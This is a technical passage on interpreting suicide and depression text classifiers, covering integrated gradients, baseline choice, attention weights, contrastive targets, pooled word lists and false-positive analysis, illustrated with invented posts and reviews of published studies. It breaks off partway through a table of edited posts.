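With every word at 1, the scores are −3 for "not", +2 for "suicidal" and +1 for "tired", the same as in leave-one-out. They match because the output changes linearly with any one word when the others stay fixed, so the slope gives the exact effect of moving that word from 1 to 0. For the same reason, gradient times input gives 0 to both "hopeless" and "despairing" in the synonym example.

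Real classifiers include curved functions, the simplest of which turns log-odds into a probability. Under the same rule, another invented post, "I'm suicidal and tired", has log-odds of +4 and a probability of 0.98. The probability curve is almost flat there, so gradient times input on the probability gives "suicidal" a score of only 0.09, although masking the word would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.27.

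Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, set a basic requirement that if a text and its baseline differ in only one input and get different outputs, that input must receive a nonzero score. Gradients break this rule where the output has levelled off. In a crisis classifier that reports probabilities, this happens on the posts it flags most confidently. Taking gradients of the log-odds instead removes this flat region, but the layers of a transformer can contain others.

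### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slopes along a path instead of taking them only at the full text. The path is a straight line from the baseline x′ to the text x. At a fraction α of the way along it, every input has covered a fraction α of its distance:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the running example the baseline is 0 for every word, so each word has the value α along the path. The slope for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5. The slope for "suicidal" is 5 − 3α, which averages 3.5, and the slope for "tired" is always 1. These averages are the scores, and they sum to 3, as SHAP's local accuracy also requires. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It always holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the model's output.

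The scores are also the Shapley values. Suppose each word returns to the masked text at a random time between 0 and 1, which produces a random order. If "not" returns at time α, "suicidal" is already back with probability α, so the expected effect of "not" is −3α. This equals the slope for "not" at point α on the path, so averaging over return times is the same as averaging along the path. The argument works for any classifier whose output is linear in each word separately.

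Without that condition the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The post "I'm suicidal and tired" shows the same effect when the methods explain its probability:

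| Method | suicidal | tired | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Integrated gradients fixes the flat-region problem, but it gives "tired" a score 1.5 times its Shapley value. In a transformer, the gap could be larger and is hard to predict, because the integration path passes through mixtures of vectors that no actual text produces.

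Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacement results. The method still has a sound mathematical basis, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

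### Steps and the completeness check

Software can't compute the integral exactly for a transformer, so it averages the gradient at m points along the path:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With one step, the only point is the full text, and a zero baseline then turns the formula into gradient times input. More steps bring the running example toward the exact answer:

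| Steps | not | suicidal | tired | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.65 | +3.35 | +1 | 2.70 |
| 50 | −1.53 | +3.47 | +1 | 2.94 |
| Exact | −1.5 | +3.5 | +1 | 3 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of its target, f(x) − f(x′), although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the gap between the sum and the target, and to add steps if it is too large. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, divide this gap by the target to get a relative error, which is 2% for the 50 steps above. When the model's output for a post is close to its output for the baseline, the target is close to zero and the relative error becomes erratic, so the plain gap is more informative.

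Passing the check shows only that the arithmetic is accurate, because any path between the same two points gives the correct sum. So does any baseline, as long as the change in the model's output is measured from that baseline.

### One number per token

A transformer doesn't receive a word as a number from 0 to 1. It receives a vector, called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, a widely used transformer. Integrated gradients gives a score to each of the 768, and the token's score is their sum:

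score of token = Σ_d (x_d − x′_d) · (average gradient)_d

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "tired" at (0.6, −0.2), the baseline at (0.1, 0.1) and average gradients of 3 and 1. The score for "tired" would be 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.2. Summing the two products keeps the sign and the completeness property. Taking the length of the vector of products instead would make every token's score positive.

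Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source library, follows the sum by dividing each token score by the square root of the sum of all the squared scores. The running example's scores become −0.38, +0.89 and +0.25, which no longer sum to 3. The ranking stays the same, but a post that barely differs from the baseline now gets colours as strong as one that differs greatly. Developers who want to compare posts or run the completeness check should keep the undivided scores.

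The library's main tool for text is layer integrated gradients. It is needed because a text enters the model as a list of vocabulary numbers, and the halfway point between word 2,000 and word 3,000 has no useful meaning. According to Captum's source code, the tool runs the text and the baseline text through the model up to a chosen layer and records the two sets of vectors there. It then feeds points on the straight line between them through the rest of the model. If the chosen layer is the embedding layer, the result is integrated gradients on the embeddings. The tool uses 50 steps by default, with a more accurate averaging rule than the one above, and can return the completeness gap.

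The choice of layer affects the scores. BERT's embedding layer combines three vectors, for the word, its position and its text segment, and the tutorial shows how to score each separately. In its question-answering example, the token that scored highest for the start of the answer was "it" using the word vector and the second half of "empower" using the position vector. At a later layer, each vector contains information from neighbouring words, so a score at that layer applies more to a position in the text than to the word there. A study that reports layer integrated gradients should name the layer.

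### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that a baseline should contain no signal and should produce a model output near zero. For text they recommended a vector of zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. They acknowledged that no real text produces such an input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in the scores from integrated gradients and speculates that the zero baseline was the cause.

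The condition on the output can't hold for both labels of a two-label classifier. If a fully masked post has a probability of 0.12 for "suicidal", it has 0.88 for "not suicidal". Reporting the baseline's output is more useful, because readers then know what the scores are measured against.

The usual alternatives to zeros are two special tokens. Padding tokens lengthen short texts so that all texts in a batch are the same length, and mask tokens replace hidden words during a transformer's first stage of training. Captum's tutorial fills the baseline with padding but keeps the text's start and end markers. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token. The padding vector is untrained, so it could by chance lie close to some word's vector, whereas the mask vector is trained to stand in for any word.

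*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports measurements that support using the mask token as the baseline. With baselines of 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. With a single token, it was about 1.4 for both, so neither was neutral for very short texts. The paper suggests that padding may do worse because training has changed its vector, which contradicts the earlier explanation that training has not. The measurements are a better reason to prefer masks than either explanation.

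A baseline that lies close to a word can badly distort the scores. Suppose that in the running example the padding vector amounts to half a "not", so the path for "not" runs from 0.5 to 1 while the other words still start at 0. Integrated gradients then gives −0.75 to "not", +2.75 to "suicidal" and +1 to "tired". If the baseline contains the whole of "not", the scores are 0, +2 and +1. Both sets sum to 3 and pass the completeness check, but the second leaves out the denial. Any token whose vector equals the baseline's gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

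Captum's default baseline is another danger. If the developer gives no baseline, Captum uses zero for every input, which for a text means the token numbered 0 in the vocabulary, not a vector of zeros. That is the padding token in BERT, but in RoBERTa, a popular successor, it is the marker that opens a text, so the baseline becomes a long row of opening markers.

Some teams now prompt a general language model instead of using a fine-tuned classifier. Mask tokens don't help with most of these models, because they learn by predicting the next token and have never seen a mask. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they also haven't learned to read zeros or padding as missing information. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative called expected gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. For text, the baseline posts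 must have the same number of tokens as the post being explained, and the scores compare that post with typical posts, not with an empty one.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also changes the path. It moves one word at a time from the mask to its real vector and holds the other words fixed. Completeness then applies to each word separately, so a word's total, before any rescaling, must equal the drop in output from masking that word. This drop is the word's leave-one-out score, which can be computed with one extra call to the classifier.

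Because the scores depend so much on these settings, it makes sense to compute them in more than one way. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) used eight versions of integrated gradients, combining probabilities or logits, a baseline of zeros or masks, and 100 or 1,000 steps. For a suicide classifier, two baselines are enough to find the words whose sign depends on the baseline, and a display should not colour those words as if their direction were certain.

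### Attention weights

Each layer of a transformer builds a new vector for every token by taking a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights, called attention weights, come from a softmax, so they are never negative and sum to one.

Ibrahimov and colleagues describe several uses of these weights in mental-health research. Some studies present the words with the highest weights in Reddit posts as indicators of suicidal thoughts. Hierarchical models for depression compute weights for the words in each post and for each of a user's posts, so they can highlight both. A model for telling depression from bipolar disorder assigns weights to periods of time to show when a user's mood seemed to matter most.

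Attention weights have no sign because they measure only how much of each word's vector enters the average. Whether a word raises or lowers the output depends on what its vector contains. Suppose a simple model gives "not" a weight of 0.5, "suicidal" 0.3 and "tired" 0.2, and its classification head turns their vectors into −2, +5 and +1. The contributions to the log-odds of the suicidal class are then −1.0, +1.5 and +0.2. "Not" has the largest weight, but it lowers the log-odds, and by less than the word "suicidal" raises them. A counsellor who saw the weights as shades of red would probably read "not" as the main sign of danger. The weights also sum to one for every message, so the total attention displayed is the same whether or not the message mentions suicide.

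One remedy is to combine the attention weights with gradients. Ibrahimov and colleagues cite a method called Attention Gradient, which restores the direction of each word's contribution, and a study that applied it to several mental disorders.

### The dispute over attention

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention gives an incomplete picture. In a recurrent network, a word can also affect the output through the network's memory, which passes information from word to word. The main dispute began in 2019, with experiments on recurrent networks with a single layer of attention.

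Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that word rankings from attention weights mostly agreed only weakly with those from gradients and leave-one-out scores. They also changed the attention weights of each trained network while keeping the rest of it fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, and for many texts they found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible highlightings go with the same prediction, a reader has no reason to treat either one as the explanation.

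In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith removed attention weights until the model's decision changed. Removing only the largest weight rarely changed it. When they removed weights from largest to smallest, they often had to remove a great many, and they typically needed to remove fewer when the order also took gradients into account. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to what matters to the decision.

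Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, in a network trained with different weights, and that a trained model might never produce the new ones. In their own experiments, they first replaced attention with equal weights. Accuracy hardly fell on some datasets, so attention mattered little there and those datasets could not show whether it explains predictions. Next they trained entire networks to copy the original network's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Finally, they fixed the weights from both kinds of network inside a simpler model that reads each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the copies' weights did, so they contained information about which words matter.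 Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are good evidence that attention weights are informative on average. But a counsellor reading one post wants to know whether the most strongly highlighted word drove the decision. Serrano and Smith's removal test comes closest to answering that question, and it gave discouraging results.

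Transformers have made attention weights harder to read. Standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, so there are 144 sets to choose from or combine. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes the two simplest options. One averages the last layer's weights, and the other, attention rollout, multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace each token's influence. Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret2* tutorial finds that the weights alone are less meaningful than scores for how much they contribute to a particular class.

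Mihaila's own method trains a small network to turn BERT's attention into importance scores, using words that human or AI annotators had marked as justifying the label. It agreed with human annotators better than thirteen other methods did, including raw attention and rollout. On hate speech, for example, it scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the best of the others scored 0.40. Attention therefore contains a usable signal, but this result measures only plausibility. Mihaila defends measuring plausibility by pointing out that tests of faithfulness rely on unnatural, damaged texts. But a network trained on human markings would tend to miss a shortcut such as "throwaway", because no annotator would mark it. Mihaila also trained and tested the method only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results don't show how well it explains false positives and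 false negatives.

In their 2026 survey, Ibrahimov and colleagues still consider attention's value as an explanation debatable, and they recommend using it alongside other methods. That seems right for suicide and depression classifiers. Attention weights take little computation and can help find words worth testing, but a display that shows only these weights should not present them as reasons for the classifier's decision.

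### Comparing the methods

Agreement with people is also a poor basis for choosing among the other methods. Saxena, Garg and Ansari (2022), in *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data*, trained four networks to sort Reddit posts by the apparent cause of the writer's distress, then compared the top words from LIME and integrated gradients with passages that annotators marked. LIME's words were closer in meaning to the passages in all 24 combinations of network and category. But the networks classified only 45–51% of posts correctly, so they may well have relied on words that no annotator would pick.

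Whether leave-one-out or integrated gradients is faster depends on the length of the text. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary call, so 50 steps of integrated gradients take about as long as 150 calls. Leave-one-out is faster for a 40-word message but slower for a long counselling session.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for a 200-word post | Signed? | Known weakness |
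|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | 201 calls | Yes | Gives 0 to words that can replace each other |
| LIME | Outputs only | 5,000 calls by default | Yes | Varies between runs; bandwidth can change the sign |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | More than 10^60 calls | Yes | Impossible except for very short texts |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Often thousands of calls, multiplied by the number of background samples | Yes | Sampling error; relies on unnatural partial texts |
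| Gradient times input | The model's gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | Near 0 wherever the output has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | The model's gradients | 50 forward and backward passes by default in Captum | Yes | Depends on the baseline; path runs through vectors that no text produces |
| Attention weights | The model's internal weights for each text | One forward pass | No | Large weights can have little effect on the decision |

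## Choosing the target and building ranked word lists

All of the methods above divide one number from the classifier among the words of a text. A classifier with three or four labels produces several numbers the developer could use, and a word can count toward "suicidal" under one choice and against it under another. The developer also chooses whether to score pieces of words, whole words, sentences or posts. Many studies then pool the scores from thousands of texts into a ranked list, such as the ten strongest words for depression. The choice of number, the choice of unit and the pooling can each change which words rank highest.

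### Predicted label or true label

Most studies explain the predicted label, the one with the highest probability. The alternative is to explain the true label, which comes from the reference annotation. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the two by computing word scores once for the predicted label's output and once for the loss on the true label. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so a word that raises the loss lowers that probability.

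The predicted and true labels differ only when the model is wrong. The scores for the predicted label then show which words supported the wrong answer, and the scores for the true label show which words supported the correct one. In a live chat the true label is unknown, so a counsellor's display has to use the predicted label or one the developer chose in advance.

With two labels, switching the target only reverses the sign of every log-odds score. The display still needs to name the target, because the colours usually depend on it. In Thomas and colleagues' plots, red marks words that support the label being explained, so it marks reassuring language in the plot for "not suicidal" and worrying language in the plots for the other two labels.

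With more than two labels, each label has its own explanation of the same text, and reversing the signs of one doesn't produce another. *Conceptualizing Suicidal Behavior* (Nguyen, Nur and colleagues, 2023) explains one machine-written sample post separately for each of four risk levels. The word scores added up to −4.08 for no risk, −1.80 for low, +7.77 for medium and +3.48 for severe. The model chose medium, and showing only that label's explanation would hide the positive total for severe. For a ranked list, the developer should use the same target for every post. Otherwise the list mixes words that support "suicidal" in some posts with words that support "depressed" in others.

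### One label or a contrast

Take an invented post, "I feel hopeless and want to disappear", and a made-up classifier with three labels. Only two of the words matter, and each adds a fixed amount to each logit:

| | Suicidal | Depressed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words masked | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "hopeless" adds | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| "disappear" adds | +2 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Full post | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
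| Probability | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Suppose masking "hopeless" lowers the suicidal logit by 1 and the depressed logit by 2. If the target is the suicidal logit alone, "hopeless" scores +1. If the target is the suicidal logit minus the depressed logit, it scores 1 − 2 = −1. Both scores are correct, because the first measures the word's effect on the suicidal logit and the second measures its effect on the difference between the two logits.

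The single logit is the weaker choice. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradients arbitrarily. If the made-up classifier added another 3 to all three logits whenever "hopeless" appeared, the word would score +4 for "suicidal" instead of +1, but the model would classify every post as before. The contrast would still be −1 because the extra 3 cancels.

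Contrastive explanations show why a classifier chose one label rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) develops them for text classifiers and calls the two labels the fact and the foil. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply integrated gradients to the difference between two logits in an image classifier, and split each score into its effect on the target and its effect on the foil. For "hopeless" those parts are +1 and −2. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, which their model often confuses, several important visual features raised both logits and partly cancelled. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the model confuses less, more features favoured only the beagle. Depression and suicidal ideation share so much language that important words may well raise both logits in a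 text classifier too, but this has yet to be tested.

Many tools explain the log-odds or the probability of one label, which looks like a single-label target but is really a contrast with all the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes explaining the softmax output as a weighted contrast. For the log-odds of label a, the slope with respect to any input is

slope of log-odds(a) = slope of z_a − Σ_{k≠a} w_k · slope of z_k, with w_k = p_k / (1 − p_a)

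In the log-odds of "suicidal", each rival label counts in proportion to its share of the remaining probability. In the fully masked text, "neither" holds 88% of that remainder, and restoring "hopeless" raises the log-odds by 0.81. If "disappear" has already been restored, restoring "hopeless" raises the share held by "depressed" from 38% to 92% and lowers the log-odds by 0.10. The Shapley value of "hopeless" is the average of these two changes, +0.35, while its leave-one-out score is −0.10. A word list that pools such scores therefore compares "suicidal" mostly with "neither" in some posts and mostly with "depressed" in others.

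An explicit contrast between two classes avoids this mixture, and the right contrast depends on the decision. A service that wants to know why a post needed any attention should use "suicidal" minus "neither", which gives "hopeless" a score of +2. A team studying why its model confuses depression with suicidality should use "suicidal" minus "depressed".

Some classifiers score each label separately. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Comorbid Depression, Anxiety, and Substance Use Disorder* (Choi, Jo and Jeong, 2026) describes a model trained on 1,661 Korean counselling sessions. The model has a separate yes-or-no output for each condition, so a session can have several labels or none. The log-odds of depression depend only on the depression output, so a single-label target has a clear meaning.

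The choice between probabilities and log-odds also affects a word list pooled across posts. A word that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 0.23, but raises a probability of 0.98 by only about 0.01. An average of probability scores therefore depends mostly on borderline posts, and words that appear mainly in the most explicit posts rank lower. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that gradients taken before and after the softmax can lead to very different conclusions about the same input. Its objection to pre-softmax scores concerns single logits and does not apply to log-odds or logit contrasts.

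### Word pieces, phrases and whole posts

A transformer may read "worthlessness" as three pieces. Suppose they score −0.3, +0.9 and +0.2, and another word in the post, "alone", is a single piece with a score of +0.6. The rule for merging the pieces decides which word ranks higher:

| Rule | worthlessness | alone | Higher-ranked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.8 | +0.6 | worthlessness |
| Maximum | +0.9 | +0.6 | worthlessness |
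| Mean | +0.27 | +0.6 | alone |

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the scores of a word's pieces, as Boulila and colleagues do, because the word scores then add up to the same total as the token scores. Mihaila takes the maximum so that all methods can be compared with human markings in the same way, word by word. The maximum is suitable for finding important words, but it misstates the evidence against a label. If a word's two pieces score −1.0 and −0.2, the maximum is −0.2, which omits most of the word's evidence against the label. Taking the mean lowers a word's score just because it has many pieces, and such words tend to be rarer. Summing is the best default for signed scores, although models that split words differently can still seem to disagree when they don't.

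Single words are often too small a unit. In the earlier post "I'm not suicidal, just tired", the Shapley values were −1.5 for "not" and +3.5 for "suicidal". If the program masks and restores "not suicidal" as one phrase, the phrase scores +2. The phrase score shows that this classifier treats a denial as evidence of suicidality, which a reader would otherwise have to work out from the separate scores.

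Units larger than a word can be scored by averaging or by removal. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over each sentence, and notes that removal methods can instead remove a whole sentence at once. Averaging dilutes the effect of a strong word in a long sentence. If one word scores +3 and the others score zero, the average is 0.75 in a four-word sentence and 0.15 in a twenty-word sentence. Removing the sentence avoids this dilution and also captures the joint effect of words that can replace each other. If "hopeless" and "despairing" from the synonym example are in the same sentence, their leave-one-out scores are both 0, but removing the sentence lowers the log-odds by 5.

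The unit being scored can be a whole post. Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Signs*, tried to predict which teenagers on De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch help forum, would later write a post expressing suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their model reads up to 30 of a user's earlier posts and replies, and SHAP gives each one a score. In a fictitious example, the two strongest items are a post about struggling to cope with school and a reply to another user who wanted advice on avoiding self-harm. The plot shows the reply under the other user's question, so a moderator could easily mistake the question for the teenager's own.

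Blum and colleagues also used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the scores were spread across each user's items. It is 0 when one item has all the weight and 1 when every item has the same weight. The average was 0.90, and they concluded that the model relies on a combination of posts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the median user had only three items. With two items, a split of 68% to 32% gives 0.90, although one item has more than twice the weight of the other.

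The most predictive item usually came within ten days of the first suicidal post, and for 23% of users it came less than a day before, which leaves little time to act on a warning. This timing doesn't show that the model gives more weight to recent posts, because if a user's only three posts were written in one week, the most predictive item must come from that week. Only about 10% of the users the model flagged went on to write a post that a second classifier labeled suicidal, so most of the explanations a moderator saw would be for false alarms.

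### Pooling scores into a list

To rank words over a dataset, a program collects the score of every occurrence and summarises them. For a word that occurs n times with scores s_1 to s_n, the two usual summaries are

mean signed score = (1/n) · Σ s_i

mean absolute score = (1/n) · Σ |s_i|

A ranked word list needs both the mean signed score and the mean absolute score for each word, preferably with the share of occurrences that are positive. Suppose "not" scores +2 in "I'm not okay" and −2 in "I'm not suicidal". Its mean signed score is 0, the same as for a word that the model ignores. Its mean absolute score of 2 shows that the word affects predictions but not in which direction, since a word that always scores +2 toward "suicidal" would have the same mean.

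Frequency causes a separate problem, which some invented words illustrate:

| Word | Scores | Sum | Mean signed | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | +2 in 50 posts, −2 in 50 posts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| today | 0 in 100 posts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alone | +1 in 40 posts | 40 | +1 | 1 |
| and | +0.05 in 2,000 posts | 100 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Thornbury | +3 in one post | 3 | +3 | 3 |

The sum puts "and" first, and both means put "Thornbury", a place name from a single post, first. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, describe the same problem: sums favour frequent words that collect a little noise each time, while averages favour rare words. They used Anchor, which marks a word if keeping it usually preserves the prediction when the rest of the text is randomly changed. They estimate how much more likely a word is to appear as an anchor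 than as an ordinary word. *TopEx* (2023) adds up absolute Shapley values and can optionally divide the sum by the word's frequency, which gives the mean absolute score.

A simpler remedy is to require a minimum frequency. If a word's scores typically vary by 1 from post to post, its mean is uncertain by about 0.2 after 25 posts (1/√25), so 20 to 30 posts is a reasonable minimum for a list in which words' mean scores differ by a few tenths. Counting authors is better than counting occurrences, because otherwise one person who writes 40 posts about the same town could put the town's name on the list.

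Adding more posts doesn't remove the noise from a ranking by mean absolute score. Suppose the model ignores a word, but the sampling in LIME or SHAP gives it random scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over many posts, the word's mean signed score shrinks toward 0, but its mean absolute score settles near 0.4 because taking absolute values prevents the errors from cancelling. A ranking by absolute scores therefore needs more accurate scores for each post. A developer can find the ranking's noise floor by looking at the scores of words that should not matter.

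Computing time limits this accuracy. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies per post, explaining 10,000 posts takes 50 million calls to the classifier. Mor and colleagues report that the public Anchor code took almost two days to process 10,000 documents, and that their optimised version took over an hour. They also test a finished list by deleting its words from every document, one after another, and averaging the resulting fall in the class's probability. A list that contains "and" by accident would score badly on this test.

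### What published lists contain

Thomas and colleagues pooled SHAP values over sessions from a dataset of 1,348 krisenchat encounters. For suicidal ideation, the influential language included references to oneself, negation, low self-esteem, an emphasis on problems, and isolation. Advanced suicidal engagement had similar features, plus absolutist words and frequent mentions of lethal methods and injuries. They warn that a token has no fixed effect in a transformer, which limits how far the Shapley values and plots generalise. The warning applies most strongly to negation, because its effect depends on what the writer negates, and treating it as a marker of ideation would be a poor way to read "I don't want to die".

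For privacy reasons, Thomas and colleagues could print only invented sessions. In one, the model gave a low score to a misspelled German phrase meaning "broke up". They first present this as robustness to typing errors, and later cite it as evidence that the model does not fully capture misspelled language. The low score fits both readings, but a developer could distinguish them by correcting the spelling and scoring the session again. A much higher score for the corrected phrase would show that the model had failed to recognize the misspelled one.

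Choi and colleagues ranked words for each condition by average SHAP value. "Depressed", "struggling" and "suicide" were among the strongest for depression, and "addiction", "alcohol" and "gaming" for addiction. Three psychiatrists judged 88.7% of the top 15 tokens per label clinically meaningful. However, 148 of the 529 sessions that the model flagged for addiction (28%) were false alarms. Choi and colleagues suspect that the model flags sessions too readily when clients mention a drink or a game as part of everyday life. If they are right, the words that make the list convincing also cause many of the errors. They conclude that the model learned real symptoms instead of artefacts of the data, but this needs more evidence because the psychiatrists' ratings only measure how plausible the words are.

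Text cleaning also affects a ranked word list. Bhuiyan, Kamarudin and Ismail (2025), in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Text with Interpretable Deep Learning*, plotted SHAP values for the top words of a classifier with 93.97% accuracy on Reddit posts. The plot has a dot for each sample, so it shows the spread that an average hides. They had removed stop words, cut the remaining words to their stems and kept at most 10,000 distinct words. A stemmer may reduce "hopeful" and "hoping" to the same stem, so "I'm hopeful again" and "I'm hoping it all ends" would contribute to the same entry.

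### A word list as a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether a pooled list could replace the model. They used a University of Maryland dataset of people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) built the dataset for *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, in which four experts placed 245 of these users at no, low, moderate or severe risk. The labels apply to users, not single posts, as Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) stress in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, so a mild post by a severe-risk user can count as severe.

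Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa, a transformer with extra training on mental-health forums, on crowdworkers' labels. They ran layer integrated gradients on the posts and stored the mean or median of each token's scores for each risk level. To label a new text, their program looked up these stored values instead of running the transformer. In some versions they also weighted each token by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection.

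On single posts with four risk levels, this fixed lexicon reached an F1 of 10.5 to 16.6 out of 100 (F1 combines precision and recall). For reference, Nguyen and colleagues also report an F1 of 58.6 for a full MentalRoBERTa model, taken from another paper. They note that the other paper included control users and regrouped the labels into three classes. The gap between the scores therefore can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the lexicon instead of the full model.

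With two merged classes, the scores look far better, at up to 87.0 for telling no risk from any risk. Nguyen and colleagues call the results for merged classes encouraging and propose the lexicon for preliminary screening. But most people in this dataset were at some risk, and a program that always gives the commonest answer would also score well. Shing and colleagues' counts (36 users at no risk, 50 low, 115 moderate and 44 severe) make it possible to calculate how well:

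| Texts and classes | Lexicon: best recall | Lexicon: best F1 | Commonest answer: recall | Commonest answer: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts, four levels | 26.8 | 16.6 | about 44 | about 27 |
| Single posts, no risk or any risk | 89.6 | 87.0 | about 89 | about 84 |
| Single posts, none/low or moderate/severe | 71.0 | 65.1 | about 69 | about 56 |
| Whole histories, four levels | 18.4 | 6.7 | 46.9 | 30.0 |
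| Whole histories, no risk or any risk | 85.3 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 78.5 |
| Whole histories, none/low or moderate/severe | 64.9 | 53.0 | 64.9 | 51.1 |

The figures for single posts are estimates based on the average number of posts per user. The calculation weights each class's recall and F1 by the size of the class. For separating no risk from any risk using whole histories, it gives a recall of 85.31 and an F1 of 78.54, which match the published numbers to two decimals. All four versions of the lexicon have exactly these scores, so they evidently labelled all 245 users as at risk. As a screening step, the lexicon would save no work because it would pass every user on to the next model.

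The lexicon did clearly better than always choosing the most common label in only one comparison, when separating lower-risk from higher-risk single posts with TF-IDF weighting. With four risk levels, it did much worse than always answering "moderate". Its recall there was close to the share of severe cases, about 25% of posts and 18% of users, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything severe. The stored values for the four levels may not have been on comparable scales, and if so, a correction for each level could have improved the results. Averaging also removes context, since a word like "not" gets the same value in every sentence. The experiment can't distinguish between these possible causes.

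Zirikly and colleagues' competition on the Maryland data had ranked systems by macro-averaged F1, which exposes this problem because it gives every class equal weight regardless of size. On whole histories, a system that always answers "any risk" gets an F1 of 92.1 for that class and 0 for the other, so its macro-averaged F1 is 46.0 instead of 78.5.

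## Reading false positives and false negatives

A ranked list shows which words usually matter to a classifier, but it doesn't explain why the classifier got a particular post wrong. Finding that out takes six steps:

1. Reread the post and decide whether the reference label is right.
2. Sort the errors by the model's confidence.
3. List the words that pushed toward the predicted label and the words that pushed away from it.
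4. Write down a hypothesis about the cause.
5. Edit the post in ways that could prove the hypothesis wrong.
6. Count how often the suspected pattern occurs, in correct decisions as well as in errors.

### Working through a false positive

The made-up classifier from the earlier sections gives "I'm not suicidal, just tired" a 0.73 probability of "suicidal". To check whether this is an error, someone should reread the post against the labelling rules without seeing the model's output or the word scores, since either could sway the decision. The writer denies being suicidal, so "not suicidal" is the right label under most rules.

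A false positive with a predicted probability of 0.73 is only 1 unit of log-odds above the threshold of 0.5. One at 0.99 is 4.6 units above it and needs a stronger cause, such as a very misleading word or a wrong label, so confident errors are the best ones to read first. It also helps to sample some borderline errors, because they reveal weaker faults that a developer would miss by reading only the confident ones.

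The Shapley values for this post are +3.5 for "suicidal", +1 for "tired" and −1.5 for "not". A list of only the positive scores would suggest that the denial had no effect on the classifier's output. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, one model's false positives had a confidence of about 0.80 although many of their top words counted against the predicted label, so such words are worth listing too.

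A reasonable hypothesis is that "not" does lower the output, but by too little to cancel "suicidal". There are two rival explanations: the classifier ignores "not" altogether, or "tired" is to blame. The following edits test all three:

| Post | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not suicidal, just tired" (original) | +1 | 0.73 |
| "I'm suicidal, just tired" | +4 | 0.98 |
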